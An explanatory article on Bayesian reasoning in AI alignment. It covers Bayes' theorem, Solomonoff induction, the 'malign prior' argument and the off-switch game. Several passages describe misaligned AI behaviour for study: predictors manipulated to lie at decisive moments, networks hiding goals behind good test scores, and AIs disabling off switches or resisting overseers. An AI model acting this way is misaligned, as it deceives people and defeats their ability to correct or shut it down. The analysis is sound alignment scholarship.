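# Probabilistic and Bayesian reasoning in arguments about AI alignment

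## What makes an argument Bayesian, and three uses of such arguments in AI alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and of what may happen if they do not. Much of the field concerns systems that do not exist yet, or properties of existing systems that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well outside them. There is little direct evidence on these matters, so researchers often argue from probabilities. Many of their arguments are Bayesian, which means that they express degrees of belief as numbers and use the rules of probability to work out how those numbers should change as evidence comes in. The name comes from Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject was published in 1763.

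A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two rules for credences. The first is that credences must behave like probabilities, so none is negative, and the credences in a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true add up to 1. The second, conditionalization, is that a person who receives evidence must drop to zero their credence in every possibility the evidence excludes and scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Someone who was twice as confident in one remaining possibility as in another therefore stays twice as confident in it.

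### Bayes' theorem and a faulty system

Bayes' theorem does the bookkeeping for the second rule. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The denominator P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which is the sum, over H and its rivals, of each hypothesis's prior times its likelihood.

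Suppose that 1% of systems of some type are faulty, and that an alarm goes off for 90% of faulty systems and 10% of fault-free ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 10 are faulty, and 9 of those set off the alarm. The other 990 are fault-free, and 99 of those set it off too. Only 9 of the 108 alarms come from faulty systems, so the posterior probability of a fault given an alarm is 9/108, or about 8.3%. Expecting an answer near 90% confuses the chance of an alarm given a fault with the chance of a fault given an alarm.

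The odds form of the theorem makes this sum easier to do in one's head. Dividing the theorem for "faulty" by the theorem for "sound" cancels P(E) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is again one chance in twelve.

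This form also makes it easy to see how two people can agree about the alarm in every detail, make no arithmetic errors, and still reach different conclusions because their priors differ. A prior of 10% leads to a posterior of 50%, while a prior of 0.1% leads to one just under 1%. A second alarm raises the posterior from 8.3% to 45%, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the second alarm merely copies the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior should not change.

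The two rules do not determine what the prior should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of seeing a hundred ravens, all of them black. Most people grow more confident that the next raven will be black, but on some coherent priors a person should grow less confident. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians want a further norm, typically one that spreads credence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to, and philosophers have long disputed that norm.

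### Acting on credences

Probabilities alone don't determine which act to choose, so expected utility theory adds a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for an agent (anyone or anything that chooses). The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. Under the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

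Suppose releasing a sound system is worth 10, releasing a faulty one is worth −200, and withholding a system is worth 0. Before any alarm, the expected utility of release is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so the owner should release the system. After an alarm, the odds are still eleven to one that the system is sound, but the expected utility of release falls to −7.5, so the owner should withhold it.

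An owner who consults the alarm, and releases only when it stays silent, can expect 8.71 instead of 7.9. The difference of 0.81 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative when the evidence is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Someone who looks at the evidence first can pick the best act for each possible result, so on average they do at least as well as someone who must pick one act for all of them. The value is zero only when the same act would be best whatever the result.

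Good's theorem holds only if gathering the evidence doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility and the agent updates by conditionalization. The gain is also an expected gain, calculated from the agent's own prior, so an agent with a bad prior can reasonably expect, given that prior, to benefit from evidence that in fact misleads it. These limits matter in alignment because one well-known argument for leaving an AI unsure of its goal assumes that a human's decision to switch the AI off gives it evidence about what the human wants, with no loss of utility from getting that evidence.

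### Why treat Bayesian reasoning as the ideal?

Two kinds of argument support the claim that every rational agent must obey these rules, not just that the rules are useful.

The older kind concerns betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If credences fix the prices at which people will bet, this person will pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the claim is true, and 30 dollars for one worth 100 dollars if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person is certain to spend 105 dollars and get back 100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, any betting prices that break the probability axioms allow a Dutch book, and prices that obey the axioms do not, given suitable limits on which bets count.

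The argument is weakest where it connects credences to bets. A person who hates gambling may be very confident of a claim and still refuse to bet on it, and anybody can avoid a sure loss by declining to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek also pointed out that the same incoherent prices that allow a sure loss allow a sure gain if the other party takes the opposite side of each bet. He breaks this symmetry between loss and gain by supposing that agents accept any bet that looks fair or better than fair. Even so, the argument is best read as exposing a defect in the credences, not as predicting that the person who holds them will lose money. Some Bayesians prefer a reason based on truth rather than money. They point out that for any credences that break the probability axioms, some other set is closer to the truth however things turn out.

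Representation theorems start from preferences. Savage proved the best-known one in 1954, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it axiom by axiom. Savage imagined a person who ranks acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for instance, leads to a pleasant walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. If the ranking satisfies six axioms, it matches the order of the acts' expected utilities under exactly one set of probabilities and one utility function, apart from the choice of the utility function's zero point and unit. The theorem implies that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms already chooses as a Bayesian would.

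How much that proves depends on the axioms. The person must be able to compare every pair of acts, including some that make no sense, such as one that yields a miserable wet walk when there is no rain. They must also obey the sure-thing principle, which requires ignoring any state in which the two options have the same result. Many people violate this principle, and not obviously through carelessness. In the economist Maurice Allais's problem, they prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the shared 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people then prefer the second. No utility function over the money alone fits both choices. Defenders of the theory reply that missing out on a certain prize is a worse outcome than just winning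 nothing, and that the description of the problem should have included this difference.

Savage's theorem concerns how preferences can be represented, so the probabilities it yields need not be the agent's actual beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge this, but add that treating them as the agent's real beliefs may be the best explanation of the preferences. This further limit matters for AI because a machine could satisfy every axiom without storing any prior probabilities.

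### When every hypothesis is false

Conditionalization redistributes credence among the hypotheses a reasoner already has. It never adds a new hypothesis, and a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the reasoner considers, with a prior above zero.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a Bayesian reasoner has a countable list of distinct theories, one of them is true, and the data are independent draws from the same source, then the reasoner's credence in the true theory will almost surely converge to 1.

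Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. The coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Suppose 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails. A fair coin produces a difference of at least ten, in either direction, in more than a third of such runs. Yet the odds are now about 4,800 to 1 in favor of the 70% hypothesis, even though it predicted around 70 heads. With more tosses the lead will eventually reverse, and the reasoner will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

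If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the reasoner does settle on a theory, but the result is arguably worse. Bengio and colleagues note that credence in such cases concentrates on the available theory closest to the truth. Here that is the 70% hypothesis, so the reasoner becomes practically certain that tails has a 30% chance when the real figure is 40%. If tails stood for an accident, the reasoner would be underestimating the risk.

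The reasoner also can't tell from its own credences that its hypotheses leave out the truth. According to Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi's *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), a Bayesian agent whose prior excludes the truth still expects to converge on it, and gives probability zero to the data on which it would fail. People can notice that 55 heads fits both hypotheses poorly and think of a third, but conditionalization doesn't include either step.

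Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and how often it fails in practice is a serious question for alignment. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves safety results for an AI that imitates a human demonstrator, but concedes that the assumption is "infeasible" in many contexts, since no computational model of a person will match the person exactly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that the problem is more fundamental, because an agent that is part of the world is too small to hold a full and accurate model of it. Researchers have proposed replacements for the single prior to address this problem.

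### Description, design and judgement

Alignment researchers put this apparatus to three quite different uses, and an objection that is fatal to one may leave the others alone.

One use of Bayesian arguments is to describe how an AI thinks, or how a sufficiently capable one would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes a rational agent as one that holds credences over the environments it might be in, updates them on what it observes, and plans the best course of action given the resulting mixture. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computer could run AIXI, so a descriptive argument should include an explanation of how a real system resembles the model. The system might carry out Bayesian updates internally, only produce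 the outputs that such updates would produce, or come closer to doing so as it grows more capable. Evidence that a system produces those outputs is not by itself evidence that it carries out the updates internally.

Bayesian reasoning can also serve as a design. The proposal is to build a Bayesian AI system, or add a Bayesian component to one, because of the guarantees that come with it. This does not require existing AI systems to be Bayesian. Bengio and colleagues study a guardrail that would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. Their bounds require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, and they leave open how to turn the mathematics into a working system. Critics can therefore object to a design by arguing that engineers cannot build it, or that its assumptions would not hold in the finished system.

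In the remaining use, the reasoners are people. They hold credences about AI, for example that a given model is concealing its aims or that advanced systems will cause a catastrophe, and revise them as test results and arguments arrive. The AI itself may work in any way. The dispute is over whether people have reasonable priors and likelihood ratios they can defend, and some critics deny that credences are the right standard for such questions at all.

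A person may accept any one of these uses and reject another. The essay *Against strong bayesianism* rejects the ideal Bayesian reasoner as a guide to thinking about either advanced AI or human reasoning, but does not object to Bayesian statistics. An engineer who agrees with the essay could still build a Bayesian guardrail because they think it blocks more harmful actions than the alternatives. A forecaster can assign a credence of 10% to catastrophe from AI systems that they do not think are Bayesian in any way.

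## Solomonoff's universal predictor and the argument that its prior can be manipulated

Conditionalization never adds a hypothesis, so one way to keep a Bayesian reasoner from leaving out the truth is to start it with an enormous list of hypotheses. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor whose list contains every computer program. Alignment researchers use it as a model of ideal prediction, but some argue that relying on it would be unsafe because some of the programs would simulate whole universes, and agents in those universes could distort the predictions for their own ends.

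### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence, a 0 or a 1, from the bits that came before. The sequence can encode any data a computer can store, including video from a camera. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence of bits. Its prior weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is called the universal prior. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) describes the prior probability of a sequence as the chance that a computer would print something beginning with that sequence if each bit of its program were chosen by a fair coin flip.

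The weights must not add up to more than 1. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves that they never do so long as no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their weights add up to exactly 1. Suppose that they are the only programs, and that they print the following:

| Program | Weight | Output begins |
|---|---|---|
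| 0 | 1/2 | 1111 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0101 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0100 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0110 |

The data begin 01. The heaviest program printed a 1 first, so the predictor deletes it, leaving a total weight of 1/2. Of the three remaining programs, two, with weights 1/4 and 1/8, print a 0 next. The predictor therefore assigns a probability of 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 75%, to the third bit being 0. If it is 0, the predictor also deletes program 111 and assigns a probability of 2/3 to the fourth bit being 1.

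Deleting programs in this way is conditionalization, so the odds between two programs don't change while both survive. If one is 100 bits long and the other 110, the odds are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024 to 1, in favor of the shorter one, and they stay the same after a million more bits that both programs print correctly. If the two then disagree, and no other programs remain, the predictor gives the shorter program's bit a probability of about 99.9%. If the other bit arrives, the shorter program is deleted and the longer one has all the weight. A group of longer programs can also match a shorter one, since 1,024 different 110-bit programs together weigh as much as one 100-bit program.

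Program length depends on the programming language. A program in one language will run in another if a translator comes with it, so the length of the shortest program for a task can differ between two languages by at most the length of the translator. Because the translator's length is fixed, the difference matters less as data accumulate, but it can still be large. A translator of 50 bits could change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of 2^50, about a million billion.

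### The error bound and what it leaves open

The main argument for trusting this predictor is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let μ (mu) be the true process behind the data, which may involve chance, and suppose that a program can compute its probabilities. Write K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest such program. Then:

sum over all t of E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

Here M_t is the predictor's probability that bit t is 1, μ_t is the true probability, E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

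The proof starts from the fact that the universal prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a mixture of all computable processes in which μ has a weight of 2 to the power of minus K(μ). The predictor's probability for any sequence is therefore at least that fraction of μ's probability for it. This means that the natural logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the predictor's is at most K(μ) × ln 2, however long the sequence is. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared error on that bit. Dividing by two gives the bound. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) also includes the factor of one half, while Chernov and colleagues add the squared errors for both possible symbols and so state the bound without it.

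If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most about 347, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats this theorem as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur. For simple problems, such as estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses, statisticians can say how accurate the estimate should be for a given n, because the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues note that the universal predictor covers too many possibilities for any useful statement of this kind. A predictor could be right for a million bits, completely wrong on the next one and right ever after, and still stay well within the bound. Its good average would not protect someone who used that one wrong prediction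 to make an irreversible decision.

Chernov and colleagues prove a sharper bound on future errors, which falls as the past data provide more information about μ. Their example is a sequence that repeats one random 512-by-512-pixel image forever. Any sensible forecaster would recognize the pattern after a few copies, yet the original bound allows about six million errors. The sharper bound reduces this to a small constant, but any bound of 1 or more still allows one completely wrong prediction.

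### AIXI, and why no computer can run either

Marcus Hutter's AIXI turns Solomonoff's predictor into an agent. At every step it receives an observation and a numerical reward, then chooses an action. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print observations and rewards. AIXI discards the programs that contradict its history, gives shorter ones more weight, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward. None of these programs can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the failures that follow when such an agent is part of the world it predicts.

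No computer could run either one exactly, however powerful it was, because deleting the right programs requires knowing what every program prints. A program that has run for a year without printing its next bit may print it a second later or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A computer can keep adding up the weights of the programs that have matched the data so far, and this total will rise towards the right answer, but nobody can know how close it is.

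The length K is also uncomputable. The reason is related to an old paradox that Bédard retells about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in only nineteen. If a program could compute K, then another program, a few thousand bits long, could search for the first string whose shortest description exceeds a million bits, and print it. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

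### Christiano's argument, premise by premise

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign". Much of the debate took place on the online forum LessWrong, whose index page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025. Of these, Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument most fully.

The argument starts from the premise that very short programs can simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. He estimates about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a way of reading data out of the grid, and rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000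 bytes as a reasonable range for the total. The universal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so simulating billions of years of evolution does not reduce the program's prior weight.

Next, the agents need a reason and a way to influence the prior. If they discover that the laws of their universe are simple, they can infer that a short program generates it, and that the program's output has some weight in the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. The program needs a rule for turning the universe into a string of bits, such as reporting the state of one cell at regular intervals. The agents could work out which rules are simplest and take control of the places those rules read.

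The agents must also find a target. Christiano supposes that they simulate other universes, look for moments when someone is about to base an important decision on the universal prior, and output the data the predictor has received so far. Their program matches the data exactly, so the predictor does not discard it. At the crucial moment, the agents output a false continuation that will lead to a decision they like. In Xu's example, users ask a predictor which program to run next, and the agents would want the answer to be a program that serves them.

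All this has an effect only if the agents' program has a sizable share of the surviving weight. The unmanipulated alternative is a program that simulates our universe and reports what one particular camera records. It must specify where in a vast universe that camera is, which may take many bits. Xu argues that the agents can save bits here by ignoring every predictor whose version of the prior gives their universe little weight, which he thinks leaves between one in a million and one in a billion of predictors. They can also ignore all but the important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these would save 30 to 40 bits, enough to multiply a program's weight by a billion or more.

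Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because the lie is nowhere in its code. The code contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the deception comes from agents who evolve there. To show that the shortest program can produce its output through something seemingly unrelated, he describes a programming language in which one must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put ordinary code inside quotation marks and add one command that runs it.

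Another objection is that agents from different universes would want different things, so their influences would cancel out. Xu answers that a program's prior weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe might dominate a given decision. Even a hundred equally strong rivals could each choose to intervene with a probability of 1%, so that on average only one would. These replies show that the influences might not cancel out, but they give no reason to expect a strong net push in any direction.

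### Counting bits in Predictoria and Adversaria

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) explains the dispute using two imagined universes, Predictoria and Adversaria. Someone in Predictoria uses the universal prior to make predictions. The inhabitants of Adversaria simulate Predictoria and interfere at important moments. The dispute is about which universe gives the shorter description of the data that the predictor in Predictoria has seen.

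Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in the debate, compared the lengths under the simplifying assumption that both universes have the same laws of physics:

- **Real Predictoria:** the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions, and a pointer to the predictor's location.
- **Simulated Predictoria:** the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions, and a pointer to the simulation.

The simulated version needs no extra bits for Adversaria's technology or plans, because these develop from its starting conditions. Dai concluded that each simulation weighs about as much as the real Predictoria. A trillion such simulations would then far outweigh the original.

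The appeal to a trillion simulations is the weakest part of this comparison. Picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides its weight by a trillion and cancels the advantage in numbers. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes the same point, that a civilization does not get a trillion times the weight by running a trillion simulations instead of one. The weight depends on how short a pointer to any one of the simulations can be.

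Wyeth reduces the question to whether the laws of Adversaria take more bits to describe than a pointer to one particular predictor in Predictoria. He first thought that Adversaria had no advantage, since its simulators must specify the predictor's location too. He later decided that most of that information adds nothing to the length of their program. The universal prior allows for data from anywhere, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a thinking being. Adversaria's inhabitants only care about influencing decision-makers, so their program already restricts the search to those.

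If this shortcut saves 250 bits and specifying Adversaria's laws takes 240, the simulation is favored by 1,024 to 1. If the figures are swapped, it is disfavored by the same ratio. Nobody can estimate either figure to within even a hundred bits, so the comparison cannot support a confident conclusion in either direction.

Adversaria's influence may also weaken over time, because every important moment that passes without interference is evidence that nobody is going to interfere. Dai replied that the simulators could stop each simulation once it had served its purpose and start again from the latest untouched state of Predictoria, so their total weight would not fall. But such a program must also specify when to interfere, and short descriptions can pick out only a limited number of moments. Wyeth concludes that the predictor would eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation, though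 perhaps only after many years, and the most important decisions might come before then.

### Could the agents study a predictor that they cannot run?

The agents live inside computer programs and can compute only what a computer can, so they cannot run the universal predictor or exactly simulate a world in which someone else does. In 2024 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked what the agents are then supposed to be looking for. They could look for people who use a practical substitute, which the agents would be able to study. But those people will have chosen one that gives answers in a reasonable time, so it favors fast programs. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years before printing anything is short but extremely slow, and the substitute would give it almost no weight. The agents would therefore be able to influence only the universal prior, which they could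 not study.

Defenders of the argument reply that manipulating a system does not require running a copy of it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals officials trust and exploit them without building a second government. The agents might likewise reason about the universal prior approximately. nostalgebraist answered that the approximations would be nested. The agents would model a predictor containing cruder versions of themselves, who would model a still cruder predictor, and a small error at each level might completely change the result at the top. Chess programs find good moves even when they model later replies very crudely, which is some evidence that nested approximations can work. But chess has fixed rules and a definite winner, and no one in the exchange produced a formal model of the disputed case.

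The objection does expose a gap in the original story. Somebody in Predictoria has to obtain an uncomputable predictor, or something close enough that the same programs dominate it, and whether the agents can succeed depends heavily on how that happens.

### Is the universal prior at fault?

Wyeth's original view was that even if such simulations had most of the weight, the predictor might be right to take them seriously. If the best available reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation and that its owners will interfere, then we should expect interference too, and the predictor's forecast is not the result of an attack.

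He changed his mind after discussions at a conference, and came to think that the universal prior contains a specific mistake. People take for granted that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data will come from a sensor on the machine doing the predicting. That fact therefore counts as a surprising coincidence that needs an explanation, and Adversaria provides one. A person who already expects to be a thinking being in a physical world has much less need for that explanation.

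Wyeth still doubts that the argument succeeds. It requires Adversaria to be simple and intelligent life to evolve there fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. Writing intelligence directly into the program would not help, since a program that can describe intelligence can point to the real predictor in fewer bits. The inhabitants must care about influencing universes they will never visit, have a lot of spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with inhabitants of other universes who have the same idea. Predictoria must be computable, and its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

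David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* that the same problem can arise without Solomonoff's prior. He imagines people asking an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with an alien civilization. The oracle reasons that real decisions of this importance are rare and simulations of them are easy to run, so it is probably in a simulation, most likely one meant to influence what oracles in real universes say. It works out what the simulators probably want, decides that they would reward surrender with signs of approval, and predicts that surrender will turn out well. This argument doesn't involve program lengths, but Matolcsi holds that Solomonoff's version has the same structure, with short descriptions in place of large numbers of copies.

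On his account, the people asked the wrong question. They asked for the most probable observation, and simulations can account for most of that probability even though they matter very little. They wanted advice that would be good if their world was real, because a decision affects far more in a real universe than in a simulation that takes little computation. They should therefore have asked for an answer that weights each possibility by how much depends on the decision.

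The two diagnoses call for different fixes. If Wyeth is right, a prior that treats the predictor as part of a physical world would remove much of the problem. If Matolcsi is right, an oracle with such a prior would still be vulnerable, since his oracle correctly models itself as a machine, and the remedy is to change what people ask of it. His argument needs fewer assumptions about program lengths but depends more on guesses about what simulators would want. A predictor with no good basis for those guesses would have no reason to shift its answer in any particular direction.

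### Limits on length and running time

A simpler remedy is to exclude slow programs. A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. A computer could in principle run it, and an error bound like Solomonoff's still holds. The predictor's total error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most about that program's length. With a strict enough time limit, no program can simulate a universe, which rules out Adversaria.

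The proposal also excludes our own universe, because an exact simulation of known physics is far too slow. The true hypothesis is therefore no longer on the list, and realizability fails. The commenter who made the proposal sees no harm in this, since scientists also work with fast approximations and the bound guarantees good predictions on average. A critic replied that the programs left on the list are efficient predictors of unknown design, and that some of them might have goals. Such a program could predict accurately except when an error served its goals. The bound would not exclude it, because its average accuracy would be excellent. The critic said that he might pay $400 for a post showing that error bounds do rule such programs out, and the exchange ended without agreement.

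### What carries over to trained neural networks

Christiano's original scenario doesn't carry over to neural networks. A neural network has a fixed number of adjustable parameters and does a limited amount of computation for each output, so it can't simulate a universe in which life might evolve. Training adjusts one network in small steps rather than searching through all programs in order of length, and any preference it has for simple solutions need not match the universal prior's. Wyeth is unsure whether the question has any practical relevance to alignment, and Matolcsi thinks probably none of it matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

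Matolcsi's version would transfer more easily, because his oracle doesn't run simulations but only reasons about them, which a capable network could do in words. But the argument applies only if people ask the network for the probability of its future observations, the network takes the simulation argument seriously enough to change its answers, and people follow those answers without checking the reasoning. Matolcsi says there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful oracle is hard to build and relying on its predictions is dangerous.

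The critic's worry about programs with goals applies more directly to networks, where it requires neither other universes nor unlimited computation. Developers select networks for their performance on training data and tests. A network that predicts or behaves well because it has another goal and is waiting for a chance to pursue it would get the same scores as one without such a goal. Good average performance therefore can't rule out the first kind of network, just as Solomonoff's bound can't rule out a single well-timed error. How likely training is to produce such a network depends on the inductive bias of training, and calculations about the universal prior give very little information about that.

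## The off-switch game: why an AI unsure of its goal may accept being switched off

Hutter's AIXI is uncertain about the world but not about its objective, which is always to collect as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes machines that are uncertain about their objective too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles for them. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are. It learns about them ultimately from human behavior. Such a design has goal uncertainty, meaning that the AI assigns probabilities to possible goals instead of having one fixed goal.

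Russell argues that people often cannot say exactly what they want, so any objective they write down is likely to be wrong somewhere. A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist its operators. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it does better by disabling its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. Russell and his colleagues argue that uncertainty about its goal can make a system corrigible without a special rule about off switches.

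### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ (theta) describes what the human wants. Both players know the prior distribution from which θ is drawn, but only the human knows its actual value. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. The robot therefore does well only if the human does, and it has to infer what the human wants from the human's behavior.

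An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers people's goals by watching them, but it assumes they simply do the task as efficiently as they can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that doing the task efficiently is often a poor way to teach. In their example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

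Suppose that θ is 0.53 and that the robot's prior treats all values as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. The robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.06 on her own move and gains 2.3 on the robot's. The shared reward makes it worthwhile for the human to teach and the robot to learn, so neither needs to be instructed to do so.

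### Three moves and one theorem

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this model to shutdown. An AI is considering an action that has value U to the human. The human knows U, while the AI has only credences about it. The AI moves first and has three options:

| AI's move | Human's reply | Value to both |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the human | None | U |
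| Switch itself off | None | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | Allow it | U |
| Propose the action and wait | Switch the AI off | 0 |

Disabling the off switch is one way of making the first move. Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The AI's incentive to wait, Δ (delta), is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

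A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. For that case, Theorem 1 of the paper gives:

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The first quantity in the brackets is the benefit the AI would lose by switching itself off. The second is the expected harm it would cause by acting at once. Waiting keeps the benefit and avoids the harm, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the AI assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

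Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the AI waits, a rational human allows the good action and stops the bad one, for an expected value of 8. The incentive to wait is therefore 8 − 4 = 4, which equals the expected harm the human prevents.

The theorem is a version of Good's result that free evidence never has a negative expected value. The human's choice reveals whether U is positive or negative, and the AI benefits from that information by leaving the decision to the human. This works only if the choice depends on U. If a power cut stopped half of all proposed actions at random, waiting would be worth half of 4, or 2, and the AI would do better to protect itself against the cut. An AI that modeled its human overseer as a similar random event would have the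 same reason to protect itself against the overseer.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting is

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Waiting is worth more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below one third. If the chance of harm is 1% instead of 20%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 − 10.1e, so the limit on e falls to about 2%. At a 0.1% chance of harm, it falls to about 0.2%. An AI that is more confident its action is harmless therefore tolerates far fewer mistakes from an equally good human judge.

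That can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether something has gone wrong, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Their Corollary 1 covers the extreme case, in which the AI is certain of U. Waiting is then optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it is no better than the best alternative.

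People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To model this, the paper uses a "noisily rational" human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β (beta) means more errors. With β = 1, this human wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but wrongly blocks one worth 5 less than 1% of the time. If the AI's credences about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

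Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

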